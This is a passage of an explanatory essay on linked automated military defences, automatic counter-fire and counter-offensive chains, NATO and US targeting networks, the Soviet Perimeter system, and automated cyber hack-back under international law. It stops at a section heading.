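# Linked Automated Military Systems: Automatic Counter-Attack, Escalation and Accountability

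## Automated defence and the step to automatic counter-attack

An automated defence is a system that detects a threat and responds to it without a separate human decision each time. Many armed forces operate automated defences that fire at an incoming missile, rocket or aircraft before a person could decide to. A single automated defence does little more than protect a ship, a base or a city. But if an armed force connects several, a detection by one can set off an attack by another, and the response can extend beyond the incoming weapon to the forces and territory of the state that seems to have sent it. If that state has also connected its defences, the two states could be fighting before either government has decided to.

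### Why armed forces automated their defences

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, is a ship's last layer of defence against missiles and aircraft. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* fact file, the gun by itself searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires, and assesses whether the target has been destroyed. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so its 1,550-round magazine is enough for about twenty seconds of firing.

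These steps are automated because there is so little time to complete them. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. A sailor would probably not have time to read a display, judge the object and ask permission to shoot before it hit.

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, guards a wider area with its own missiles and has two modes. The army psychologist Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely, and when the Army fielded it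 in 1984 it told crews to leave automatic mode off. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. According to Hawley, such engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in step by step.

The number of incoming missiles matters as well as their speed. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy*, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system have fully autonomous modes because a missile salvo can exceed what a human crew can handle. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised automatic defences against attacks that leave too little time for a person to respond.

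Most of this older automation is simple. In an April 2026 report, ARI, an American policy group, describes Aegis and Patriot as running on fixed if-then rules, so that a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why. Operators on Aegis ships set some of the rules themselves in "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. People still decide, but in general terms and before anyone knows which object will meet the conditions.

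### Interception, counter-fire and counter-offensive operations

An armed force can respond to an attack by hitting very different targets, and it matters which of these responses a machine is allowed to start.

| Response | What it hits | Where | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | The incoming weapon | In flight, usually near the defender's own side | An operator, or software under rules set beforehand |
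| Counter-fire | The place or unit that fired | The launch point, usually on the opponent's side | A commander, or software if the defender has automated this step |
| Automated counter-offensive operation | Other forces or territory of the opponent | Beyond the immediate source of fire | Nobody afresh: linked systems start it |

Suppose a truck-mounted launcher parked in an orchard fires twenty rockets at a military base fifteen kilometres away across a border. The base's radar detects them, and its guns shoot down the ones heading for buildings. This is interception, and nearly all its effects occur in the air above the base. If the radar was wrong and there were no rockets, the defender has wasted ammunition or, worse, hit one of its own aircraft.

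The radar has also tracked the rockets' path, which a computer can use to trace them back to the orchard. Artillery then shells the orchard in what is called counter-fire. The truck may have driven off by then. The shells kill people on the other state's territory, either the rocket crew or, if the estimate was inaccurate or too slow, people who live next to the orchard.

Suppose the same radar report also goes to software that monitors the whole border. The software classifies the salvo as the start of a larger attack and assigns aircraft and missiles to strike a headquarters, an ammunition depot and an air-defence radar sixty kilometres behind the orchard. This is an automated counter-offensive operation, because nobody at those places fired anything and no commander looked at this salvo and chose to attack them. If the rockets were a local provocation, or came from a battery firing without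 orders, the government on the other side sees an offensive begin for no reason it knows of.

The categories can overlap. Phalanx also engages aircraft, and shooting down a crewed bomber before it releases its bomb both stops the weapon and kills the crew. For rockets and missiles, the steps are fairly distinct. Counter-fire shifts the attack from the weapon to the opponent's people, but still directs it at the place the fire came from. A counter-offensive operation can strike elsewhere, and only the software's rules and the reach of the connected weapons limit what it hits.

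### The human in, on or out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's role in these decisions by its place in a "loop", the cycle from detection to action. Scharre and Horowitz define three positions. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person before continuing; for a weapon, a person must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene, as with an armed landmine. Patriot's mode switch moves its operator from in the loop to on the loop.

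American policy does not require the stricter arrangement, with a human in the loop. Pentagon officials often cite such a rule, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not appear in the governing directive, number 3000.09. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded the defence of North American airspace, told a Senate committee that the forces had to move from "in the loop" towards "on the loop" to act fast enough.

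A person on the loop may be able to do little. Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision because they must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then understand a situation immediately. He judged that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. His view drew partly on the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft.

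In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects instead to the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" themselves. He argues that which one applies to a person depends on how the loop is drawn. A driver whose cruise control keeps its distance from the car in front is in the loop if the process is driving, but only on the loop if the process is holding speed and distance. He wants the Pentagon to drop the terms and ask for meaningful human control across a weapon's whole development and use.

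His point applies even more strongly to linked defences. An officer who approves every interception at one battery is in the loop there. If the same radar track also triggers a strike by a missile unit two hundred kilometres away, nobody is in that second loop, and the officer may not know it exists. The terms are still usable for a single use of force, where one can ask who had to approve the shot or who could have stopped it, but they convey very little when applied to a whole network.

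### Where the idea of automatic counter-attack comes from

The international law scholars Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) asked in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* how machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, might change a state's decision to use force. In one of their examples, an unmanned underwater vehicle identifies an object, interprets its movements, establishes that it is a foreign unmanned weapons platform, and responds almost instantly when the platform fires a missile. They wrote that programmers might go further and "link up different systems, facilitating automated counter-offensive operations". Such a defence could draw on the resources of an entire armed force.

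They also saw how the choice of target could widen. An algorithm told to find the most effective way to stop an attack might recommend striking a command centre instead of a missile installation, even though nobody had programmed it to launch an offensive.

All of this was still in the future when they wrote. They described the automated systems then in service as mostly fixed and defensive, built to react to incoming threats and limit the harm. Most computer defences also only protected themselves, by blocking traffic or disconnecting, although the three writers thought automated cyber counter-attack was relatively near. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's inventory, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), supports their picture of the time. It found that deployed systems that were linked only shared sensor data and target information, and that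 weapons that coordinated their actions towards a common goal were still in development or demonstration.

Deeks and colleagues expected states to go further because of speed. A defensive algorithm is valuable because it responds immediately, and a human check slows it down, so they thought states would be strongly tempted to rely on the algorithm alone. This is convincing for interception and for attacks through computer networks. It is much less convincing for a strike on the depot sixty kilometres behind the orchard, which will still be there in ten minutes. A state would need another reason to automate such a strike, such as mobile targets that soon move away, or a fear that its own missiles will not survive the next salvo. Deeks and colleagues also had doubts about the software's judgement, because states have suffered few recognised armed attacks since 1945, which leaves little data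 to train on, and because governments sometimes move troops as a bluff.

Two bodies of law apply to such a counter-attack. The law on the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, determines when a state may use force against another state. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits such force, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Customary international law limits self-defence to necessary and proportionate force. International humanitarian law (IHL) determines how the parties may use force once fighting has begun, whoever started it. Among other things, it requires them to direct attacks only at military targets and to spare civilians as far as they can.

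Most argument about military AI has concerned international humanitarian law (IHL). Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, call the use of AI in the decision to go to war relatively neglected. Linked defences make that decision central, because when software answers a salvo with an offensive, the response amounts to a finding that an armed attack occurred. The state will have to defend that finding and show that it took care to avoid a mistake.

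### How far autonomy has come by late 2026

Weapons that choose their own targets are now in use. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that no person had been steering it. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images it used to hold its course and code that, they said, showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

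It seems that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and the software picked the final target there, such as propane tanks. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that the drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed these people does not appear in the article. Still, it is hard to explain why a drone would have no antenna if somebody was flying it.

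Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and Kryzhanivska (2026) notes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator.

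These are autonomous attacks. A person started the Zaporizhzhia strike by sending the drones, and no other system triggered it by detecting an attack. Automatic counter-attack requires that trigger, and there is little public evidence that any state has fielded it in linked systems for operations beyond interception. In January 2026, Erskine and Miller still treated automated self-defence that could start a war as a future possibility, though they think AI will soon have a more direct part in such decisions.

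Some components of an automatic counter-attack already exist. According to Moffett, the US military's Maven Smart System helps generate more than 1,000 targets a day. ARI says a person then decides what to do with them. An automatic counter-offensive operation would need such a list of targets and a detection that triggers the attack without a person's decision. Armed forces have good reason to keep the settings of their automated systems secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none exist. They are also building networks that could carry a detection from one system to the weapons of another.

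## How separate systems are joined into one chain from detection to attack

Eight steps lead from a radar echo to an explosion on the opponent's territory. In most armed forces, several units divide these steps among themselves, often using equipment from different manufacturers. When their systems are linked, each unit's output becomes the next unit's input. The table shows the steps for the rockets from the orchard.

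| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What software already does | Where a person sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar echoes, sound, heat, images | A report that something is at a certain place | Almost everything | Sets the sensor up and watches the display |
| Merging of tracks | Reports from several sensors | One track for each object | Almost everything | Sorts out conflicts that the software flags |
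| Classification | Speed, height, size, replies to radio queries | A label such as "rocket" or "hostile" | Most of it, under preset rules | Corrects the label, if there is time |
| Estimating the launch point | The early part of the track and a terrain map | A coordinate with a margin of error | The whole calculation | Checks whether the coordinate is plausible |
| Choosing a weapon | The target and the weapons within reach | A proposed pairing | Ranks the options | Picks one |
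| Authorisation | The proposal and the rules on using force | Permission or refusal | Gives permission for interceptions in automatic mode | Normally decides on strikes against the ground |
| Firing | Permission and a coordinate | A weapon in flight | Aiming and guidance, sometimes the launch | Launches, or watches the launch |
| Assessing the result | Radar, video, satellite images | "Destroyed" or "not destroyed" | All of it for some interceptors, part of it for strikes | Studies the images |

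### From an echo to a target

Brigadier Chris Gent, who oversees new technology at NATO's land command, described the start of this chain using the example of a microphone that picks up a drone. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* that the alliance has to decide what to do with the raw data, process them, pass the result to a neighbouring country if necessary, and respond in time to be useful.

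Two radars rarely report exactly the same position for an aircraft, so before merging their reports, software has to work out whether they describe one object or two. It compares the gap between the two positions with the error it expects from each radar. Suppose one radar is typically wrong by 100 metres and the other by 200. Their combined error is √(100² + 200²), or about 224 metres, so reports 300 metres apart probably come from one aircraft and reports a kilometre apart from two. If the software merges two reports, it gives the better radar four times the weight, and the merged position has an error of about 89 metres, less than either radar's own error. Users further along the chain get a more accurate track, but they may not learn that the two radars reported different positions.

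Armed forces send such tracks over data links. According to Großwald's *Linking the Frontline*, the NATO standard, Link 16, carries tracking, targeting and command data in real time among fighter aircraft, air-defence batteries and mobile artillery. Data can therefore already pass from air-defence radars to artillery.

Classification software labels a track once its confidence passes a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how the label will be used. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the harm from ignoring a real attack, and *C* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting has the lower expected harm when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). For a gun that defends a base, with no friendly aircraft nearby, a wasted burst might do 1 unit of harm and a missed rocket 50, so the gun should fire at anything with more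 than about a 2 per cent chance of being a rocket. For a strike across a border, a mistake might do 500 units of harm and a failure to strike still only 50, which puts the threshold at about 91 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is realistic. Air-defence software that is sensibly tuned for interception will label many tracks "hostile" on evidence far too weak to justify a strike. If the network passes on only the word "hostile", an artillery unit cannot tell which threshold the track had to meet.

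Once there is a target, software can compare it with every weapon in range, including those of allies. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva, summarising NATO documents obtained by the German newspaper BILD, reports that commanders would quickly see which country had the best means to respond, from jamming and cyber operations to various weapons. At this step, an algorithm could also propose a command centre as the target instead of a launcher. Deeks and colleagues gave this as an example of how machine learning could help a state stop an attack.

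Machines can evidently carry out the end of the chain, the firing itself, with little human work. *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (Defence Industry Europe, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the US Army launched drones from an uncrewed ground vehicle at its Grafenwöhr training area in Germany, and that the drones struck a target autonomously. The test does not show that the Army would let a distant sensor trigger such a strike.

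After an interception, the same radar often shows whether the missile broke up. After a strike on a ground target, someone has to look at the site again, usually with a drone or satellite. If the target is judged not destroyed, the chain returns to the choice of weapon. If the armed force has automated that judgment too, a single detection can lead to several strikes.

### What changes when a detection triggers a strike

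An interceptor's radar or seeker has to follow an object in flight until impact, so if there is no object, the interceptor usually finds nothing to hit. A missile aimed at the orchard's coordinates has no such check and will explode there whether or not the orchard ever held a launcher.

The strike depends instead on four inferences: that the rockets were real, that they came from the orchard, that the other state's forces fired them, and that those forces had orders to do so. Suppose the probabilities are 98, 95, 90 and 80 per cent, each assuming that the earlier inferences are correct. The chance that all four are correct is then 67 per cent. Interception depends only on the first. Counter-fire often needs only the first two, since anyone firing rockets from the orchard is a danger to the base. An attack on the headquarters and the depot sixty kilometres further back makes sense only if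 all four are correct. Radar can help with only the first two, because its echoes don't show whose forces fired the rockets or whether they had orders.

### Tracing a shell back to its gun

A counter-battery radar sweeps a thin beam along the horizon. When a shell crosses the beam, the radar follows it for a few seconds and repeatedly measures its distance, direction and elevation. Once a shell has left the barrel, its path depends almost entirely on gravity and the air, so a computer can fit a trajectory to the measurements and trace it back to the ground on a terrain map to estimate the gun's position. The computer can also trace the trajectory forwards to predict where the shell will land.

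The radar never sees the gun, and its errors grow on the way back. Take a radar fifteen kilometres from the gun, with random errors of one milliradian (about 0.06 degrees) in its bearings. At that distance each measurement is off by about 15 metres to one side. The computer fits a line to *N* sideways positions. At a moment *d* seconds before the middle of the track, the line has a typical error of

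15 metres × √(1/*N* + *d*²/*S*),

where *S* is the sum of the squared time gaps between each measurement and the middle of the track. For twenty measurements spread evenly over four seconds, *S* is about 30. If the radar catches the shell early, so that the middle of the track comes six seconds after firing, the sideways error at the gun is about 17 metres. If a hill hides the first part of the flight and the middle comes at twelve seconds, the error is about 33 metres.

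More measurements would reduce this error, but they would not reduce an error that all the measurements share. If the crew has aligned the radar one milliradian away from true north, the estimate moves by 15 metres however long the track is. An error in height also shifts the estimate. A shell that leaves the barrel at 30 degrees travels about 1.7 metres forward for every metre it climbs, so a 20-metre error in the terrain map moves the estimated launch point about 35 metres along the line of fire. Rockets are harder to trace than shells because their motors burn during the first part of the flight, and the calculation has to use an assumed thrust.

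An error in the estimated launch point carries over into the strike. If the total error is 50 metres, artillery shells that scatter by a further 20 metres will typically miss the launcher by √(50² + 20²), or about 54 metres. A guided missile that lands within 5 metres of its coordinate will still miss by about 50 metres, because the coordinate itself is wrong. If a farmhouse stands 50 metres from the launcher, the estimate alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

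Delay can matter more than any of this. A truck that drives off at 30 kilometres an hour is 500 metres away after one minute. Artillery officers therefore have a good reason to automate counter-fire, but the sooner they fire, the less chance anyone has to check the target area before the shells arrive.

### How harmless approvals add up

An automatic attack can become possible without anyone having approved one. The armed force in the orchard example might make five changes over three years. First, an air-defence commander lets other units receive the radar's tracks. A software office then allows a program to label the tracks because the operators are overworked. The artillery installs software that estimates launch points, and its officers check the estimates before they fire. Planners introduce a program that suggests a weapon for each target. Finally, in a crisis, a headquarters that fears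 losing contact with its batteries connects that program to the launchers and lets it fire at any launch point labelled "confirmed".

The first four changes were harmless because a person handled the next step. The fifth looked harmless to the headquarters, which took "confirmed" to mean confirmed by an officer, but by then a program was applying the label.

New network designs make such a combination easier to overlook. Stars and Stripes (2026), the newspaper of the American forces, reported on a NATO data trial in which participants compared existing networks to a telephone switchboard, with a separate connection for each pair of systems. The new network works more like a radio channel that any user can join. Linking every pair among 100 systems takes 4,950 connections, while a shared channel needs only 100. Setting up each separate connection was a nuisance, but it gave someone a chance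 to ask why an artillery unit wanted a particular radar's output. On a shared channel, the officer who approves the radar's connection may not know which weapons other people will connect later.

Deeks and colleagues expected the decision software to consist of separate algorithms too. One might indicate that a forcible response was necessary, and another might predict the response's effects so that the state could keep it proportionate. They also distinguished algorithms that inform a decision from algorithms that make one, and considered the first far less radical. In a linked chain, though, an algorithm that informs decisions can become one that makes them, without any change to its code, if somebody connects its output to a launcher.

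### The American networks: IBCS and Maven

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is the clearest example of linking for interception. A Patriot battery traditionally relied on its own radar, which covers only a sector in front of it. IBCS merges tracks from many sensors for launchers to use. In a July 2021 test at White Sands, New Mexico, the Army combined data from two F-35 fighters, a Marine Corps radar, two Sentinel radars and a Patriot radar. A Patriot missile then destroyed a mock cruise missile while a second target jammed the radars. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in April 2023. The weapons on this network are interceptors, so a bad track could bring down a friendly aircraft but could not by itself cause a strike on a ground target.

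Maven deals with targets on the ground. According to the technology site The Decoder, the US military launched Project Maven in 2017, Google left it in 2018 after its staff protested, and the software company Palantir took over. Maven began as a program to find objects in drone video. The current Maven Smart System combines data from many sources on one map and helps military staff turn a detection into a proposed target. The Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion.

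Maven is part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a larger effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the American services and their allies. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced that a first, minimal version was working. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, after only six months of contract work, and NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. For ground targets, these systems cover the middle of the chain, from merging data to choosing a weapon. They leave authorisation to a commander unless someone connects them directly to the next step.

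### NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

NATO's land forces are planning to join the whole chain along the alliance's border with Russia and Belarus, under a plan called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI). TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* gives the distance as 3,500 kilometres. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, the American planner who led the plan's development, explained it in an interview with Manea (2026). The planners fear that Russia could seize territory before the allies agree on a response, and then use nuclear threats to keep it. They want a border zone in which only machines operate. Sensors would find the attacking force, attack drones would disrupt it, and long-range weapons would destroy what was left.

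Ruitenberg (2026), in *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*, reports that a "data backbone" will connect thousands of sensors and weapons, including microphones, cameras, anti-drone weapons and ground robots. Each country would keep its data in its own cloud, but Rosenberg said that one country could still detect a threat and pass the information to a second country, which would engage it. During the trial in June 2026, engineers sent Lithuanian radar data to Finnish equipment of the kind platoon leaders would use. By the end of that month, six countries besides the United States had joined the network. Gent told Janes in May that NATO wanted to run its first test linking a sensor in one country to a weapon in another by the end of 2026. He also confirmed that the developers were integrating large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

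The plan includes strike weapons. Gent described a unified network with "both offensive and defensive effectors". An effector is anything that acts on a target, from a jammer to a missile. *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Blanco, 2026), an article by the US Army's V Corps, lists HIMARS rocket launchers and Spike missiles, and describes AI-enabled sensors that direct weapons towards identified threats. Rosenberg adds one-way attack drones, bomber drones and missiles in shipping containers.

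The plan's targets go beyond whatever fires first. Its oldest component, from the spring of 2025, is a concept for taking down three Russian complexes of long-range weapons that could keep NATO reinforcements away. Rosenberg objected to calling the initiative simply defensive, because it also has to threaten something Russia values. MDAA, an American group that campaigns for missile defence, writes that NATO could extend the uncrewed zone "to the east ahead of crisis as authorities change". It is unclear from this wording whether the zone would stay on allied territory. However, NATO officials present the strikes as a response to an invasion, and no public account describes a rule under which a single rocket would trigger them.

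Who would decide to fire is less clear. AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026) reports that General Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, said the sensors would activate drones, robots and automatic air defences, but any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility". A commander can be responsible for a rule he approved months earlier, so this promise would still allow a good deal of automation. TechRadar reports a stricter promise, that human operators will have the final say on whether a drone may strike. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data backbone, told TechRadar that people decide what a drone does without having to fly it.

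Two other statements weaken these assurances. Gent said that the sensors of different countries should be able to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". He said one hurdle is that the allies disagree on whether to let autonomous sensors fire effectors at all. Rosenberg listed "autonomy authorities", the rules on what machines may do by themselves, among the gaps still to close, and called such gaps solvable. An effector can also be a jammer or an interceptor drone, so neither officer was necessarily talking about missiles. But the network they describe would be technically capable of going from detection to strike without a pause, and thirty-two governments would have to require one by policy.

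The first stage is narrower and covers the interception of drones. NATO aims to have an initial ability to conduct counter-drone operations in 2027 (Adamowski, 2026, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*). Eight countries, including Latvia, form the first group (Teige, 2026, *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*). The wider aim is a kill web, a network in which any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon. Major General Christopher Norrie spoke at the same December conference of "one kill web, nation-to-nation" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*).

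### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union linked detection to nuclear retaliation through a system called Perimeter. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not establish a link to the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating it. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike had killed the leaders.

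Much of the public detail about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet missile forces who talked to American researchers and journalists after the Cold War. In his account, the system went on duty in 1985 and stayed dormant unless the leadership switched it on in a crisis. Once on, the system used seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions. If it found signs of one, it checked whether its lines to the General Staff still worked. If a line worked and no further signs of attack appeared during a waiting period, the system shut down. If the lines were dead, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the nuclear missiles on the ground.

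Perimeter required several conditions to hold at once, which protected it against many single faults. An earthquake, for example, might shake the seismic sensors and cut cables, but it would not produce radiation. The same requirement meant that Perimeter might have failed to respond to a real attack if one set of sensors had broken down. The system automated only detection and the handover of authority to fire, so people still had to launch the weapons.

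Former Soviet officers and designers have contradicted one another about how much Perimeter's crew mattered. Some described a fully automatic version that would have needed no crew, and others said the leadership had considered such a design and rejected it. It is also unclear whether the crew had a real choice or would simply have carried out standing orders. Officers cut off from Moscow, with instruments that indicated nuclear explosions, would have had very little other information. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but its current sensors and rules are secret.

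Schwartz and Horowitz note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American dead hand, arguing that it would deter an attack on Washington.

### The argument from speed

Military planners have serious reasons to join detection and attack into one chain. One is saturation, when more weapons arrive than operators can handle. Twenty rockets fired from fifteen kilometres away arrive after about forty seconds, which leaves an operator two seconds for each. The EFDI planners face the same problem on a larger scale. Rosenberg pointed out that Russia assembled between 150,000 and 190,000 soldiers on Ukraine's borders in 2022, and that NATO would need much longer to do anything similar. Machines are supposed to offset that advantage in numbers before NATO's soldiers have to fight. Schiff argued that the flying should be automated because "we don't have a million pilots".

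An opponent will also try to cut communications. If a battery must wait for approval over a radio link, jamming the link stops it from firing. Network engineers can respond by adding routes. Citing the same leaked documents, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* that if one node of the planned web drops out, another takes over. Commanders can also give authority in advance to someone at the battery. Perimeter's designers did this for the most extreme case, and they still left the final decision to people in a bunker. Lost communications are therefore a strong reason to delegate authority to a junior officer, but they are a reason to leave people out only where nobody can be present, as on a drone.

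Militaries also face faster opponents. In the older procedure Stanciuc describes, a drone flagged a target to headquarters, analysts checked it, and a firing order went down the chain of command. An opponent who skips the checking will shoot first. Deeks and colleagues quote a senior Obama-era Pentagon acquisitions official who argued that robots that had to wait for human permission would lose to enemy AI that did not. This argument is plausible for a duel between two drones.

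Critics reply that a person in such a chain may still have no time to judge. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that speakers at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets. A study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and the office of NATO's chief scientist concluded that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for human error and misperception. Hawley had earlier made a similar observation about Patriot crews, whose systems were far simpler.

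Timing each step of the chain separately is more useful than treating it as a single stretch of time, as both sides tend to do. Suppose the older procedure takes twenty minutes, including two for a commander to judge the target. If software cuts the other eighteen minutes to one, the whole chain takes three. Removing the commander would save another two minutes. That matters for the truck in the orchard, which can drive a kilometre in that time, but an armed force could keep the commander's two minutes for every target that cannot move.

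An officer has those two minutes only if proposals arrive slowly enough. Moffett's figure for Maven, more than 1,000 targets a day, works out at one every 86 seconds around the clock, which is too fast for one officer to spend two minutes on each. Ten officers on duty at all hours would have about fourteen minutes for each target, so the shortage of time results partly from staffing decisions.

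## Automatic counter-attack in cyberspace

To automate counter-fire, an armed force has to connect a radar to guns, but a computer under attack is already connected to the computer attacking it, so the defender can reply over the same connection. Software carries out both the attack and the reply, and both can finish before anyone has read the first alarm. Deeks and colleagues therefore considered cyber operations the most obvious place for states to let algorithms respond by themselves.

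There is also more hostile traffic than people could read. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that Japanese agencies recorded 686.2 billion attack-related packets (small units of data) in 2024, eleven times as many as in 2015. That is about one for each internet address every thirteen seconds. Many were probably only probes for weak spots, but something has to sort them. The traffic also gives developers many examples for training software.

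Attack software has also improved. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which programs defended themselves and attacked one another in a simplified test environment, without human help. According to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, the winner, Mayhem, found and patched flaws in its own software and exploited flaws in its rivals'. As of late 2026, AI agents can find previously unknown flaws in real software and use them to break into networks by themselves.

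Some cyber attacks are slow, though. A program that erases disks can spread through a network in minutes, but spies often stay in a network for months, and a defender who discovers them has time to think.

### From blocking to striking back

The mildest response stays inside the defender's own network. For example, a firewall blocks traffic from a suspicious address, or software disconnects an infected computer. This is the cyber equivalent of interception, and it raises few legal problems because it doesn't affect anyone else's machines.

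Software can also trace the connection and enter the attacking server to inspect it. Most states would treat this as espionage, which international law largely does not regulate in peacetime. France and Iran, however, regard any penetration of their systems as a violation of sovereignty.

A hack-back is a cyber operation against the systems from which an attack appears to come, and is the equivalent of counter-fire. It may delete the attacking program, or overload or wipe the server apparently used in the attack. The defender can also strike systems that had no part in the attack, such as a port's computers or a military command network, to force the opponent to stop. This is a counter-offensive operation rather than counter-fire. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, classes such strikes as offensive even if the motive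 is defence.

Blocking has to be immediate, but each further step is less urgent. Once a firewall has stopped the traffic, the defender can usually take an hour to decide what to do about the attacking server. A flood of requests is an exception because it can fill the defender's internet connection before it reaches the firewall, but the internet provider can often filter the flood upstream.

### Three tasks for the programmer

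To respond lawfully, an automatic system must do more than detect attacks well. According to Deeks and colleagues, the programmer must make the software classify the incoming operation under the law, start a response that the law allows against it, and keep that response within legal limits such as necessity and proportionality.

The legal classification of a cyber operation depends mainly on its effects. An armed attack permits forcible self-defence. A less serious breach of international law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts intended to make the offending state stop its breach. The same code can fall into either class, because a program that erases disks may destroy a week's work at a ministry but kill patients in a hospital. Software can detect the erasure immediately, but any deaths are reported hours later, if at all.

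States also disagree about how serious a cyber operation must be to count as an armed attack. Stroppa compares their positions in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for a NATO-accredited research centre. Germany and Britain look for death, injury or physical damage. France would also count very serious economic damage, and the United States holds that self-defence potentially applies to any illegal use of force. When Stroppa wrote, no state had publicly called a cyber operation an armed attack, so there were no agreed examples for software to learn from.

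A programmer could still encode one state's view, with a lawyer's help, and revise it when a new government changes that view. Stroppa argues that the scale and effects of an attack are qualitative and that no program can capture them. This was a fair objection to software built from fixed rules. Current AI models can compare a written account of an incident with legal criteria, so the greater obstacles now are the lack of facts in the first seconds and disagreement about the right answer.

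Matching a response to the classification is easy to code. A table can pair each class of attack with responses that lawyers have approved, and software can read it almost instantly. Any error in the classification carries over into the response.

Software can partly test whether a counter-attack is necessary by blocking the traffic first and going further only if the attack continues. The Australian paper works through an imaginary program, Chaos, that blocks the traffic, then traces its source, then disrupts the attacking computers. But force in self-defence is necessary only if peaceful means would also fail, and no program can establish within three seconds whether a telephone call to the other government would stop the attack.

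Proportionality requires an estimate of harm. A countermeasure must not do excessive harm compared with the injury it answers, and self-defence may use no more force than it takes to end the attack. Deeks and colleagues compare this estimate to predicting civilian harm from a strike, which armed forces do with models. They thought a solution might be only a matter of time, although a program would also have to weigh the overall harm to the other state. Any such estimate depends on what else the target machine does, and a hack-back program usually lacks that information.

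The designers of an offensive program can study their target beforehand, but an automatic hack-back has to run against a machine that nobody has examined. Stuxnet, which reportedly came from the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Its designers had written it for particular computer configurations there, so it did not deliver its payload when it spread to other countries.

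### An attack through a hospital

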